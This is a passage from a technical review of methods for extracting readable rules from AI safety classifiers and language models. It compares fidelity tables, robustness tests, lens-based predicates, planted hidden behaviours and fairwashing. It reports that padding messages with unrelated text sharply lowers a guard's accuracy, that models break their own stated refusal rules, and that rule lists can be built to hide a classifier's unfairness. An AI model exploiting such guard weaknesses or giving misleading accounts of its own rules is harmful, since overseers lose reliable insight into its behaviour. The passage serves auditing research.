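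The finished rules are also easy to misread. In GloVE, the rule "harmful if cutting off heads, despite culinary context or genuine inquiry" applies only if the message contains the first concept and at least one of the concepts after "despite". Most readers would assume that the verdict holds with or without the culinary context, but a message about cutting off heads with neither a culinary context nor genuine inquiry doesn't match this rule. If the guard allowed some other cooking question, the policy may also contain "harmless if culinary context, despite cutting off heads". Both rules match the fish question, with opposite verdicts.

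### Fidelity on two guard models

Gajcin and colleagues compared GloVE with GELPE on seven standard data sets, using Granite Guardian 3.2 (5 billion parameters) and Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters). The table gives the fidelity scores.

| Data set | Granite Guardian: GloVE | Granite Guardian: GELPE | Llama Guard: GloVE | Llama Guard: GELPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
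| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| AgentHarm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| SafeRLHF | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| XSTest | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| BeaverTails | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

On Granite Guardian, GloVE was ahead of GELPE on six data sets and tied with it on BeaverTails. On Llama Guard, GELPE was ahead on five data sets, though often narrowly, and GloVE was ahead only on SafeRLHF.

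The highest scores should be compared with a baseline because HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests contain only harmful prompts, according to the paper *Granite Guardian* (2024). On such a set, the single rule "always harmful" agrees with a guard exactly as often as the guard flags a prompt. In *AprielGuard* (2025), researchers at ServiceNow measured that rate for what appear to be the same two guards. Granite Guardian flagged 99% of SimpleSafetyTests and 100% of HarmBench, and Llama Guard flagged 99% and 96%. "Always harmful" would therefore score higher than GloVE in three of the four cases and about a point lower in the fourth. GELPE's scores on SimpleSafetyTests, 0.22 for one guard and 0.99 for the other, probably reflect little more than its rules' default verdict.

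The mixed data sets are a better test. In the version of BeaverTails that the Granite Guardian paper describes, 1,733 of 3,021 replies are harmful. XSTest has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones, many of which contain words that would be alarming in another context. GloVE got its lowest scores for Granite Guardian on these two sets, and it did only moderately well on them with Llama Guard.

Gajcin and colleagues don't give the scores of constant verdicts on these sets, but they can be estimated because the paper also gives F1. If A is the fidelity in the table and F is the F1 score, then the share of messages that the rules and the guard both flag is

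F(1 − A) / (2(1 − F)).

Comparing GELPE with Llama Guard on XSTest gives an A of 0.63 and an F of 0.08, which means they agree in flagging about 2% of prompts and in allowing about 61%. Llama Guard therefore allows at least 61% of the prompts, so a rule set that never flags would have an A of at least 0.61, higher than GloVE's 0.60. On BeaverTails, the same calculation gives an A of at least 0.70 for never flagging, compared with 0.73 for both GELPE and GloVE.

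GloVE's rules contain more information than this comparison suggests. Their F1 on XSTest was 0.66, against 0.08 for GELPE, because they reproduce nearly all of Llama Guard's flags. But they also flag many prompts that Llama Guard allows. By the same formula, GloVE's rules and Llama Guard both flag about 39% of the prompts and both allow about 21%. Since Llama Guard allows at least 61%, the rules alone must flag about another 40% of the prompts. An overseer reading these rules would conclude, mostly wrongly, that Llama Guard blocks a lot of harmless questions, which is the fault XSTest was designed to find.

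The results for Granite Guardian are better. GloVE scored 0.83 on the OpenAI moderation set and 0.84 on SafeRLHF, while giving the same verdict every time would have scored at most about 0.65 and 0.70. On these sets, the rules clearly capture something about how the guard classifies text.

All these estimates are rough, and a difference of two or three points between methods means little, because the published figures are not always consistent with each other. For example, two sets of verdicts that match 95% of the time can have an F1 of at most about 0.97, but the paper reports 0.99 for GloVE on SimpleSafetyTests. GloVE's scores also vary between experiments. In a separate test of the FactReasoner step, the full method scored 0.74 on the OpenAI moderation set with Granite Guardian, nine points lower than in the main experiment.

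Fidelity was also misleading in that separate test. Without FactReasoner, GloVE's rules for Llama Guard on the OpenAI moderation set had an F1 of 0, so they reproduced essentially none of the guard's flags. They still agreed with the guard 73% of the time, compared with 56% for the full method. On BeaverTails with Granite Guardian, the reduced version agreed with the guard 64% of the time and had an F1 of 0.78. A rule that labels every reply harmful would get the same scores if the guard flagged 64% of the replies. The full method agreed with the guard 69% of the time.

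The rules also describe only one setting of each guard. Granite Guardian computes a probability of harm, and its developers expect users to choose their own thresholds. An operator who lowers the threshold gets more flags, and rules extracted at the old threshold won't predict the additional ones.

### When the wording changes

Gajcin and colleagues also tested whether small changes to a message affect the guards and the rules. They took 100 messages from each of five data sets and altered them in seven ways. For three of these, a language model added unrelated text at both ends, expanded the message without changing its meaning, or replaced words with synonyms. The other four imitated typing errors, such as stray punctuation. They then measured how accuracy against the correct labels changed. The largest effects were on Granite Guardian with the OpenAI moderation set:

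| Alteration | Change in guard's accuracy | Change in rules' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text added | −0.29 | +0.04 |
| Message expanded | −0.26 | −0.07 |
| Synonyms substituted | −0.24 | −0.07 |
| Punctuation inserted | +0.19 | −0.02 |

Gajcin and colleagues count the small changes in the right-hand column as a strength because they mean the rules are more robust than the guard. That is reasonable if the rules are to replace the guard. A filter should classify a threat the same way whether or not someone has pasted a recipe in front of it, and on this data set the rules came much closer to doing so than the guard did.

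For an auditor, the same result means the rules fail as a summary of the guard. Padding the messages lowered Granite Guardian's accuracy by 29 points, a serious weakness that is easy to exploit, and an auditor would have no reason to suspect it from the rules' behaviour. The rules also missed the effect of stray punctuation, which greatly improved the guard's performance.

On the full data set, the guard and the rules differed in accuracy by only one point. If the same was true of the 100 sampled messages, the rules were about 32 points more accurate than the guard after the unrelated text was added. The two must then have given different verdicts on at least about 32% of the padded messages, so fidelity was at most about 68%, compared with 83% in the main experiment.

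Larger rule sets would probably not help, because neither method has a predicate such as "has unrelated text around it". GloVE takes its concepts from arguments about whether a message is harmful, and nobody arguing that point would mention padding or punctuation. An auditor could find the weakness without any rules, by altering messages and querying the guard, then add the predicate by hand.

Robustness can also be a sign of empty rules. A rule that calls every message harmful gives the same verdict however a message is rewritten, so its accuracy never changes. On HarmBench, padding lowered Granite Guardian's accuracy by 18 points and the rules' accuracy by one point, but this is weak evidence that the rules are good, because a constant verdict is almost always right on that set. The XSTest results are probably unusable because both guards and both sets of rules show a change of exactly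 0.0 for all seven alterations, which may be due to an error in matching the labels.

### Asking a model for its rules

Asking a model what its rules are would take much less effort. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) tried this with four general-purpose language models from 2024 and 2025. The rules concern what each model refuses, not what a separate classifier blocks. For each of 45 categories of harm, Mittal asked the model when it refuses, when it complies, and whether the framing of a request matters. A judge model sorted the answers into four types: absolute (always refuse), conditional (refuse unless some condition holds), adaptive (framing matters too) and opaque (too vague to test). Mittal then sent the models prompts in fresh conversations and measured how often their behavior matched their stated rules.

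| Model | Categories with an absolute rule | Opaque | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | 0% | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76% | 0% | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80% | 0% | 0.25 |
| o4-mini | 44% | 29% | 0.80 |

DeepSeek's stated rule, for instance, was to always refuse requests for religious proselytising, but it wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism when asked. It broke this rule on all ten test prompts in the category. The four models gave the same type of rule for only 5 of the 45 categories, so one model's rule is a poor guide to another's. The opaque cases came from o4-mini, which sometimes refused to describe its policy.

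A single Facebook post is enough to refute an absolute rule. The consistency scores are harder to interpret. All of the 14,072 mismatches came from plainly harmful prompts, for which absolute, conditional and adaptive rules all predict a refusal. A model that refused every such prompt would therefore score 1.0 on them, whatever exceptions it had claimed. GPT-4.1's stated rule on surveillance, for example, includes an exception for professional security work. Testing that claim would require requests that meet the condition and similar ones that don't.

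Another problem is that some of o4-mini's apparent consistency may come from a separate classifier. Mittal ran the models through Microsoft's Azure service, which has its own content filter, and counted prompts that this filter blocked as refusals by the model. DeepSeek-V3.1 was also both the judge and one of the models under test. A second judge, GPT-4o, agreed with 87% of its classifications, and most of the disagreements concerned o4-mini.

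### Other recent methods

Some researchers infer a decision-maker's policy from its choices instead of asking for it. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* introduces readable models that learn a human or AI annotator's safety policy from the labels alone, on the grounds that annotators' stated reasons often don't match how they decide. In *Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences*, Calderon, Ein-Dor and Reichart have a language model propose concepts that distinguish the replies a judge prefers from those it rejects, then fit a regression whose weights people can read. Their method produces a scorecard of concepts rather than a list of rules like GloVE's.

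Calderon and colleagues still depend on a language model to propose the right concepts. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* compares methods for finding concepts in embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents a text. Sparse autoencoders, which break these numbers down into many separate features, produced substantially more interpretable concepts than the alternatives and predicted the judges' preferences about as well. They might reveal a predicate that no language model would propose, though a person would still have to work out what each feature means. Both studies concern preferences between replies, so it is unclear how well their methods would describe a guard model's decisions to block.

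A guard can also be trained to explain its verdicts. Islam and Surdeanu train one small model both to classify a prompt and to mark the words that justify the verdict, because they think explanations added afterwards, such as LIME's, may be unfaithful. The training labels for the marked words come from GPT-4o-mini, so the model learns to mark the words GPT-4o-mini would mark, although they found the explanations faithful to the verdicts in their own tests.

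A follow-up model, LR-GUARD, learns a compressed form of a larger model's reasoning about each prompt and writes it out only on request. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) reports that LR-GUARD runs 19.4 times as fast as the larger model and that its written explanations closely resemble that model's reasoning. As with the written rationales discussed earlier, this resemblance doesn't establish that the reasoning produced LR-GUARD's verdict, and each explanation covers only one prompt.

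## Experiments with rules read from a classifier's internal activity

The rules that Gajcin and colleagues extracted from Granite Guardian did not capture the effect of padding because none of the rules had a predicate for it. Researchers with access to a model can look for missing predicates in its internal activations. If a classifier treats fictional messages differently, its activations must differ too, even if nobody has thought to write a predicate for fiction.

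### Neurons as predicates

The simplest internal predicate checks whether one neuron, a single number in one layer, is above a threshold. *NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) builds rules from such predicates. For each neuron and class, it picks the threshold with the highest "purity", which is the share of inputs in the class for which the neuron is above the threshold plus the share of all other inputs for which it is below. Purity ranges from about 1 for a useless neuron to 2 for a perfect one. The method keeps the purest neurons for each class, records which combinations of their predicates occur in the data, and condenses these into shorter rules with a decision tree.

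An artificial test shows why using a network's internal activity can help. Each input is a list of ten numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct answer is "yes" if exactly one of the first two rounds to 1. Greedy tree learners fail on this pattern because neither number is informative alone. A standard tree learner working from the inputs agreed with the trained network on only 53.0% of cases. NeuroLogic's rules agreed on 90.3%, presumably because some of the network's neurons already combined the two numbers.

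NeuroLogic's 92.0% fidelity on another small benchmark, a set of breast tumours, is less informative. One type accounts for 91.3% of the tumours, so a rule that always predicts that type would probably do about as well.

Geng and colleagues also tried DistilBERT, a language model with 66 million parameters, trained to sort tweets into anger, joy, optimism and sadness. Rules over neurons in the last of its six layers classified 80.58% of tweets correctly, compared with 80.59% for the model itself. Two classifiers with these accuracies could still disagree on up to 39% of tweets if they made their mistakes on different ones. The last layer is also close to the model's output, so its neurons may largely contain the same information as that output. Rules from the third layer classified 62.8% of tweets correctly.

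Rules about neurons are hard for people to understand, so the researchers translated them into words. They masked words in a tweet that matched a rule and recorded which ones made the rule stop matching. For sadness, these included "sad", "depression", "lost" and "nightmare". A keyword classifier built from such words had an F1 of 0.499 for sadness, better than the 0.297 of a standard emotion dictionary. The score still suggests that the translation lost much of what the neurons had detected.

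### Lenses and sparse autoencoders

A lens translates activations directly into words. In its last step, a language model converts the final layer's activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same step to an earlier layer's activations. It works reasonably well on layers near the end of the model but poorly on earlier ones, which represent information differently.

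The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, corrects for this difference. The researchers measure how a small change to an activation in one layer alters the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. They average the result over a thousand prompts, which gives one matrix J for each layer. The lens is then

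scores = U × norm(J × h)

where h is the activation vector, norm is a rescaling step, and U is the model's own conversion from final activations to token scores. The logit lens is the same formula without J.

The highest-scoring words are those that the activation makes the model more likely to output, on average over many contexts. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes the scores as an approximate expectation over future outputs, mainly the nearest ones. The words need not appear in the text. In an example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the lens shows "ERROR" while Claude processes code with a bug that nobody has mentioned. An auditor could therefore get the predicate "contains a bug" without having thought of it first.

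The lens can also miss predicates. Its basic form covers only concepts that are a single token. It works best in the middle layers, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) puts at about 38% to 92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even there, Gurnee and colleagues found that the part of the activations the lens can express in a few words never accounted for more than 10% of the activations' variance, so the rest could contain a shortcut that the lens misses.

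A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features out of thousands. These features aren't limited to concepts with one-word names, but they come unlabeled.

### How J-Miner builds a rule

Gao and colleagues use the Jacobian lens to supply predicates for J-Miner. They fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, separately for six yes-or-no tasks: spam in text messages, sentiment in tweets, formality, sentiment in film reviews, toxicity in comments, and sarcasm in headlines. For each classifier, J-Miner works as follows:

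1. Apply the lens at every token of a message, in the middle and late layers, and keep the three highest-scoring words each time.
2. Pool these words into one list per message. Drop the task's own label words, such as "toxic", and any word that is on the lists of fewer than 3% of messages.
3. For each remaining word, compare how often it is on the lists of flagged and unflagged messages, and rank the words by the difference.
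4. Keep up to 16 words as yes-or-no variables. Fit either a linear scorecard or a logical rule with at most five conditions. In both cases, the target is the classifier's verdict.

Suppose the lens shows "hate" for 70% of flagged comments and 10% of the others, a difference of 60 points. The rule "flag if *hate*" then agrees with the classifier on 70% of flagged comments and 90% of the others, an average of 80%. This average is always 50% plus half the difference, so step 3 puts the best one-variable rules first.

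Ranking doesn't necessarily find the best combination, because two highly ranked words may carry the same information. Finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-hard. The fidelity lost by using the ranking seems small, since the two top-ranked variables had a mean fidelity of 81.1%, against 82.1% for the pairs that an exhaustive search selected.

One tweet reads "the 1st twilight is soooo bad". The lens shows "amazing" at "soooo", which counts towards a positive label, but "bad" and "worse" outweigh it. The total score is −2.255, so the scorecard labels the tweet negative, as the classifier does.

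### Fidelity on the six tasks

The table compares J-Miner with two baselines. One always gives the classifier's more common verdict, and the other is a scorecard fitted in the same way to 16 words that appear in the messages.

| Task | Constant verdict | 16 literal words | J-Miner, 1 variable | J-Miner, 16 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 50.0% | 92.3% | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Tweet sentiment | 56.2% | 62.3% | 69.8% | 84.3% |
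| Formality | 51.5% | 78.7% | 83.3% | 95.3% |
| Film reviews | 52.2% | 69.8% | 76.0% | 89.5% |
| Toxicity | 57.2% | 61.0% | 77.8% | 90.5% |
| Sarcasm | 54.8% | 66.3% | 58.3% | 75.0% |
| Mean | 53.7% | 71.7% | 76.7% | 88.8% |

The logical rules did slightly worse than the scorecards on all six tasks, scoring 89.5% on toxicity and 69.3% on sarcasm. When Gao and colleagues repeated four of the tasks with five other language models, J-Miner also beat literal words on every classifier.

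The scorecard had almost no advantage over literal words on HateXplain, a hate-speech task with more than two possible labels, reaching 66.0% compared with 65.3%. The classifier was right on only 62.2% of those posts. This is discouraging for content moderation, where policies often draw similar distinctions between kinds of offensive speech.

Literal words are also a weak baseline for toxicity, because abusive language draws on far more than 16 words. The experiment doesn't compare J-Miner with concept rules such as GloVE's, so it is unclear whether predicates read from activations are better than those a language model can propose.

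The test sets have equal numbers of positive and negative examples, so these figures don't apply to live traffic. If the toxicity rules disagreed with the classifier on 9.5% of both flagged and unflagged comments, and the classifier flagged 1% of comments, the classifier would have flagged only about 9% of the comments the rules flagged.

The variables may also partly restate the verdict. J-Miner excludes "toxic" as a variable, but "hate" could be another name for the same internal judgement, and a rule like "the classifier flags comments it judges hateful" explains very little. The prompt states the task before the comment, so the classifier could be forming a verdict while it processes the comment.

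Gao and colleagues have some evidence against the simplest version of this worry. Rules from layer 14 alone had a fidelity of 89.0% on toxicity, although the label read directly from the end of the prompt at that layer matched the final verdict only 55.8% of the time. The classifier had therefore not yet produced its answer there, but the comment's tokens could still hold partial verdicts. When the researchers ignored the lens's output at full stops, exclamation marks and question marks, fidelity fell from 90.5% to 85.3%. Some of the useful information was evidently at the ends of sentences, where the classifier could well store a running judgement.

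On four of the tasks, the researchers also replaced the Jacobian lens with the logit lens and, separately, with sparse autoencoders trained for each task. Mean fidelity was 89.9% with the Jacobian lens, 90.8% with the logit lens and 91.7% with the autoencoders. The main difference was readability. All 16 toxicity variables from the Jacobian lens were complete English words, but only three of those from the logit lens were. Across the four tasks, most of the logit lens's variables were word fragments or text in other scripts. The autoencoders had the highest fidelity, but their features have no names.

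### What a variable called "hate" means

The word that names a variable appeared in the message for an average of only 9.8% of the variable's activations across the six tasks. For toxicity, the figure was 1.5%. In one toxic comment, the lens showed "hate" at the words "dark" and "shameless".

The literal matches carried little of the information. When Gao and colleagues refitted the toxicity scorecard to count a variable only if its name appeared in the comment, fidelity fell to 45.8%, well below that of a constant verdict. With only the non-literal activations, fidelity was 90.7%. An overseer who read "flag if *hate*" as a rule about the word "hate" would therefore be wrong about nearly every case where the rule applies.

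Reading a variable's name as a concept is safer, but still a guess. For example, one variable that counts towards toxicity is "absolutely", which is unlikely to be a concept in any moderation policy. Negative conditions are also easy to misread. A message can satisfy "not *bad*" without being favourable, because the condition only means that "bad" was not among the lens's top three words anywhere in the message.

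A moderator also cannot apply these rules by hand, because checking a variable requires the classifier's activations and the lens. Automatic monitors that apply rules to activations, covered in a later section, can still use them. A person reading the rules needs at least a sample of messages for each variable, with the tokens where it was active marked.

### Following the classifier into its mistakes

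The six classifiers made 281 mistakes on the test messages, and the 16-variable scorecards reproduced 186 of them, or 66.2%. On the messages that the classifiers got right, the published figures imply agreement of about 90%. Each task has only two verdicts, so when a scorecard didn't reproduce a mistake, it gave the correct label. An auditor who relied on the scorecards to find the classifiers' faults would therefore miss 95 of the 281 mistakes.

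The scorecards still did better than literal words, which reproduced 50.9% of the mistakes. A stricter comparison kept J-Miner's variables but refitted their weights to the correct labels, so the weights contained no information about the classifier's verdicts. That version reproduced 179 mistakes, only seven fewer than with the original weights.

Fitting the weights to the classifier therefore added almost nothing specific to the classifier's faults. The choice of variables might have added more, since J-Miner selected them using the classifier's verdicts and read them from its activations. Testing this would require comparing these rules with rules whose variables depend on neither.

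### Running the rules without the classifier

Gao and colleagues next tried to run the scorecards without the classifier. They trained a text model with 33 million parameters to predict the 16 variables from the message, and left the scorecard's weights unchanged. They trained a second version of the text model to predict the variables and also match the classifier's verdicts.

| Source of the variables | Mean fidelity | Recovery of the original variables (F1) |
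|---|---|---|
| Classifier's activations | 88.8% | exact |
| Text model trained on the variables | 91.1% | 0.686 |
| Text model trained on variables and verdicts | 93.3% | 0.655 |

The scorecards agreed with the classifier more often when the variables were partly wrong than when they were right. The first text model got an average of 3.7 of the 16 variables wrong, and the second got 4.2. On sarcasm, the additional training raised fidelity from 84.8% to 89.3% while recovery of the variables fell from 0.466 to 0.363.

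This happened because the errors tended to favour the classifier's verdict. When the second text model's errors changed a score, they moved it towards that verdict 91% of the time. For the tweet about *Twilight*, the first text model left out "amazing" and added seven negative variables that the lens had not shown. These errors changed the score from −2.255 to −8.782, a much more confident negative, for reasons mostly absent from the classifier's activations.

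In effect, the text model does much of the classifying itself and then sets the variables to match its verdict. When the same model was trained to predict verdicts without any rules, its mean fidelity was 92.8%, about the same as with rules. A company could truthfully describe such a system as 16 readable variables with a fixed scorecard and 93% fidelity, even though about a quarter of the variables on a typical message would differ from those in the classifier it imitates.

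### Checking causes by deleting words

A variable can predict a verdict without helping to cause it, so Gao and colleagues edited messages to test whether the scorecard's variables help cause the classifier's verdicts. For each message, they took the active variable with the most weight in the scorecard, deleted the words where the lens showed it, and checked whether the classifier's score moved in the direction the scorecard predicted. For comparison, they deleted the same number of random words from the same message.

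In the comment with "dark" and "shameless", deleting those two words changed the classifier's score from +7.00 (toxic) to −6.13 (not toxic). Deleting "won" and "best" left the classification unchanged. Across all suitable toxicity examples, the score moved as predicted after 59.4% of targeted deletions and 37.9% of random ones. The average difference between targeted and random deletions across the six tasks was 12.5 points.

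This shows that the lens locates words that matter to the classifier. It is weaker evidence that the variable itself matters, because deleting "shameless" removes an insult as well as switching off the "hate" variable. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that one edit can change several variables at once. About four in ten targeted deletions on toxicity also failed to move the score as predicted, and only 219 of the 600 toxicity examples were suitable for the test.

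Editing the activations is a more direct test. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens words at each token in Claude Sonnet 4.5, except for words the model was about to output. Doing this over a wide range of layers reduced accuracy on multi-step reasoning problems to near zero but left sentiment classification essentially unaffected. In another experiment, the lens showed "Spanish" while Claude processed a Spanish passage. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed Claude's answer about which language the passage was in, but Claude still continued the passage in Spanish.

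A word can therefore be readable from a model's activations, and predict its output well, without the model using it for the task. J-Miner's classifiers are much smaller models, each fine-tuned for one task, so they may work differently. Until someone removes "hate" from their activations and checks whether the verdicts change, it is safer to treat J-Miner's rules as good predictors of the verdicts than as descriptions of how the classifiers reach them.

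### Checking causes by switching off neurons

*Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich, 2026) starts instead from the causal effects of neurons. Its method, MechaRule, switches off neurons in a language model by replacing their values with an average, and learns rules for when this changes the model's behaviour. In the paper's arithmetic task, the model solves problems such as "127 + 58 =", and the behaviour studied is whether it answers correctly.

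MechaRule first needs groups of problems to test. A language model proposes predicates, such as "the first number is divisible by 3", that might separate the problems answered correctly from those answered incorrectly. RuleSHAP, a rule-extraction method covered in the next section, combines these predicates into rules, and each rule divides the problems into two groups.

The next step is to find neurons that, when switched off, change the outcome for at least 20% of the problems in either group. One model had about 43,000 candidates, too many to test one at a time. MechaRule therefore switches off many neurons together, discards sets with little effect, and keeps halving the others until single neurons remain. On arithmetic, it found 480 of the 803 influential neurons that exhaustive testing identified, including 97 of the 101 strongest. It used at most about 4% as many tests.

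Finally, MechaRule learns a rule for each influential neuron that predicts which outcomes will change when that neuron is switched off. Each rule's score is its Matthews correlation, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Suppose switching off a neuron changes the outcome for 20 of 100 problems. A rule that picks out 15 of those 20 and wrongly picks five others has a correlation of 0.69.

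Across the main experiments, 399 of 1,749 influential neurons had rules with a correlation of at least 0.70 on held-out examples. The share was higher on arithmetic, at 241 of 485. Even there, the researchers could not find good rules for when about half of the influential neurons mattered.

The arithmetic count is somewhat unreliable. GPT-J, an older model that answered only 2% of the problems correctly, accounts for 310 of the 485 neurons. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, 114 of 135 neurons had good enough rules on held-out problems, but only 41 did when Sovrano and colleagues fitted and scored the rules on all the problems. Rules normally score better on the data used to fit them, so the held-out problems may have been unusually easy to predict.

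The researchers also checked whether the initial rules helped the search. When they scrambled the labels before learning those rules, the number of neurons with good final rules fell from 399 to 124. When they used no initial rules and instead grouped examples with similar activations, the number was 342. Most of the benefit seems to come from having any sensible grouping of the examples.

For arithmetic, MechaRule switched neurons off only while the model was writing its answer. This failed in a test on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers found reliable neurons for that task only when they also switched neurons off while the model processed the question. A safety classifier would probably need neurons switched off at both stages too, because its whole answer may be a single word.

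If MechaRule were applied to a filter, it might produce the rule "if a message about weapons is fictional, switching off this neuron makes the filter flag it". This would be much stronger evidence of a fiction exception than a verdict that matches one, because the rule identifies part of the mechanism. But the exception may also depend on other neurons, and the rule would not cover fictional messages that the filter already flags. An overseer would still need a separate rule set to predict what the filter blocks.

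## Controlled tests of hidden behaviour and misleading summaries

We don't know exactly how a guard model decides, so a plausible rule with high fidelity may still describe the process wrongly. Experimenters can get round this by creating test cases where they know the right answer in advance. Some plant a behaviour in a model and check whether rule extraction finds it. Others deliberately build a misleading surrogate and check whether the usual tests expose it.

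### Planting behaviours in language models

In *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?*, Sovrano (2025) planted behaviours in five language models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1. The planted rules changed the style in which the models explained various topics. The results therefore concern language-model behaviour and apply to safety classifiers only by analogy.

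Each model first produced between about 4,000 and 10,500 topics related to climate, health or gender equality. It scored every topic from 1 to 5 on eleven properties, such as how common, positive or controversial it was. The model then had to explain each topic. Whenever a topic's scores met a hidden condition, the test software added an instruction to the prompt. There were three sets of instructions:

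- The simple set asks for a single sentence if the topic scores 4 or less for commonness, and for several paragraphs otherwise.
- The middle set asks for several paragraphs if the topic scores at most 2 for commonness and at least 3 for positivity. If positivity is 4 or 5, it also asks for a negative slant.
- The hard set adds convoluted wording if the topic scores 1, 3 or 5 for how many disciplines it spans, but not if it scores 2 or 4.

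Sovrano measured the length, readability, sentiment and subjectivity of the answers, and had the models rate them for three misleading styles. Each pairing of a hidden condition with a measurement it affects counts as one trigger, for a total of 14.

The task is easier than auditing a real filter because the hidden conditions use the same eleven scores that the extraction methods receive as inputs, so no predicate can be missing.

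### RuleFit, SHAP and RuleSHAP

RuleFit, which Jerome Friedman and Bogdan Popescu published in 2008, starts by growing many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the trees before it. Every path through a tree becomes a candidate rule. RuleFit then looks for the weights w that minimise

½ × Σ (v − Σ w_k r_k)² + α × Σ |w_k|

Here v is the measured output for one topic (such as the answer's length), and r_k is 1 if rule k applies to that topic and 0 if it doesn't. The penalty α forces most weights to exactly 0, and the rules with nonzero weights are the summary. Unlike in a rule list, several rules can apply at once, and their weights add up.

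SHAP, from 2017, measures how much each feature contributes to a prediction. It starts from a baseline input, switches the features to their actual values one at a time, and records how much each switch changes the output. The effect of a switch can depend on the order, so SHAP averages over different orders.

SHAP can identify the features that matter to a filter, but its values may not show whether the rule joins them with "and" or "or". Suppose a filter flags only messages that both name a weapon and ask for instructions. SHAP compares a message that does both with a baseline message that does neither, switching on the features one at a time in each possible order. The second feature raises the output from 0 to 1, and each feature comes second in half of the orders, so each gets a value of ½. If the filter instead flags messages with either feature, the first one switched on raises the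 output from 0 to 1, so each again gets ½.

RuleSHAP, Sovrano's method, uses SHAP to guide RuleFit. It combines the SHAP values for all topics into one importance score per feature. When it grows trees, it picks features at random, with important ones more likely to be picked, and it reduces the penalty on rules that use them. It also ranks the finished rules by weight alone, whereas RuleFit ranks rules lower if they apply to very few or very many cases. This would matter for a safety filter, because a rule about nerve agents applies to almost no messages.

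### How often the methods found the planted rule

The main measure is mean reciprocal rank at 1, which is the share of cases in which the true rule comes first in the method's ranking. A rule counts only if it matches the planted one exactly, including its thresholds. The five models and 14 triggers give 70 cases, and the published scores translate into these counts:

| Instructions | Cases | RuleFit | RuleSHAP |
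|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 15 | 6 | 10 |
| Middle | 25 | 8 | 18 |
| Hard | 30 | 8 | 12 |
| All | 70 | 22 (0.314) | 40 (0.571) |

Ordinary decision trees found none of the planted rules. Most of RuleSHAP's advantage came from using SHAP to choose features while growing the trees. It found 13 rules without that step and 33 without the adjusted penalty.

RuleSHAP did about as well on the middle triggers as on the simple ones, but much worse on the hard ones, with 12 successes out of 30. Even that figure probably overstates how well it handles hard triggers. A path through a tree can pick out only one unbroken range of scores, so no single rule can express "1, 3 or 5". The hard set also includes the middle set's conditions, and at least some of the 12 successes were rules for those.

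The extracted lists were also far too long. RuleSHAP produced 7,757 rules across the five models and RuleFit 8,857, which is more than 100 for every planted trigger. Some of the surplus rules are fragments of a planted rule or may describe a model's ordinary habits, but none is the rule the auditor is looking for. Sometimes the ranking makes it clear where to stop. In one list for GPT-4o, the planted rule had a weight of about 2,006 and the next rule, a narrower version of it, had 111. But in 30 of the 70 cases the top rule was not the planted one, and an auditor who didn't already know the planted rules could not tell which cases those were. The published scores imply that the planted rule was among the first three in about 50 cases and among the first ten in only a few more.

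Most failures were near misses, with the right measurement or direction but at least one wrong condition or threshold. Sovrano therefore also tested whether the top rule picked out the same topics as the planted trigger, using the Matthews correlation, where 1 is a perfect match. The median was 0.76 for RuleSHAP and 0.75 for RuleFit. RuleSHAP found the exact rule almost twice as often as RuleFit, but the two methods' top rules matched the trigger about equally well by this measure.

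A nearly correct rule can still help an auditor decide what to test, though it would be a poor basis for certification. For example, a rule with a slightly wrong threshold would show roughly which topics to test, and new prompts could then locate the correct threshold.

Sovrano also extracted rules from unmodified models. The rules for one Llama model correctly predicted the direction of an effect on about 97% of new topics. This shows that the patterns are stable, but there was no known answer to check the rules against.

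Sovrano concludes that the benchmark is not evidence that current methods can solve complex behavioural auditing, and that RuleSHAP only narrows the gap. Sovrano also acknowledges that the planted triggers are simpler than many real behaviours. Even a method that receives all the right predicates ranks the wrong rule first in 43% of cases, so an auditor who has to guess the predicates should expect to do worse.

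### Searching for a flattering rule list

So far, the person extracting the rules wanted to find the true ones. A company whose classifier treats one group unfairly might prefer rules that hide this. Aïvodji and colleagues coined the term fairwashing for promoting the false impression that a model is fair, and built an algorithm, LaundryML, to show how easily rule lists can do it. LaundryML looks for the rule list with the lowest value of

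(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

Disagreement is the share of people for whom the list and the model give different decisions. Unfairness is the difference between the rates at which the list gives two groups favourable decisions. With β at 0, this is the ordinary search for an optimised rule list. With a higher β, the search accepts more disagreement to get a list that looks fairer. After finding the best list, LaundryML removes one of its conditions from the menu and searches again. It collected 50 lists for each setting this way, and the company can publish any of them.

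The researchers tried this on two models. One used US census records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, and the other used Florida court records to predict whether an offender would reoffend within two years. The researchers chose the list with the highest fidelity among those that appeared no more than half as unfair as the model.

| Prediction | Groups compared | Model's unfairness | List's unfairness | Fidelity |
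|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Gender | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
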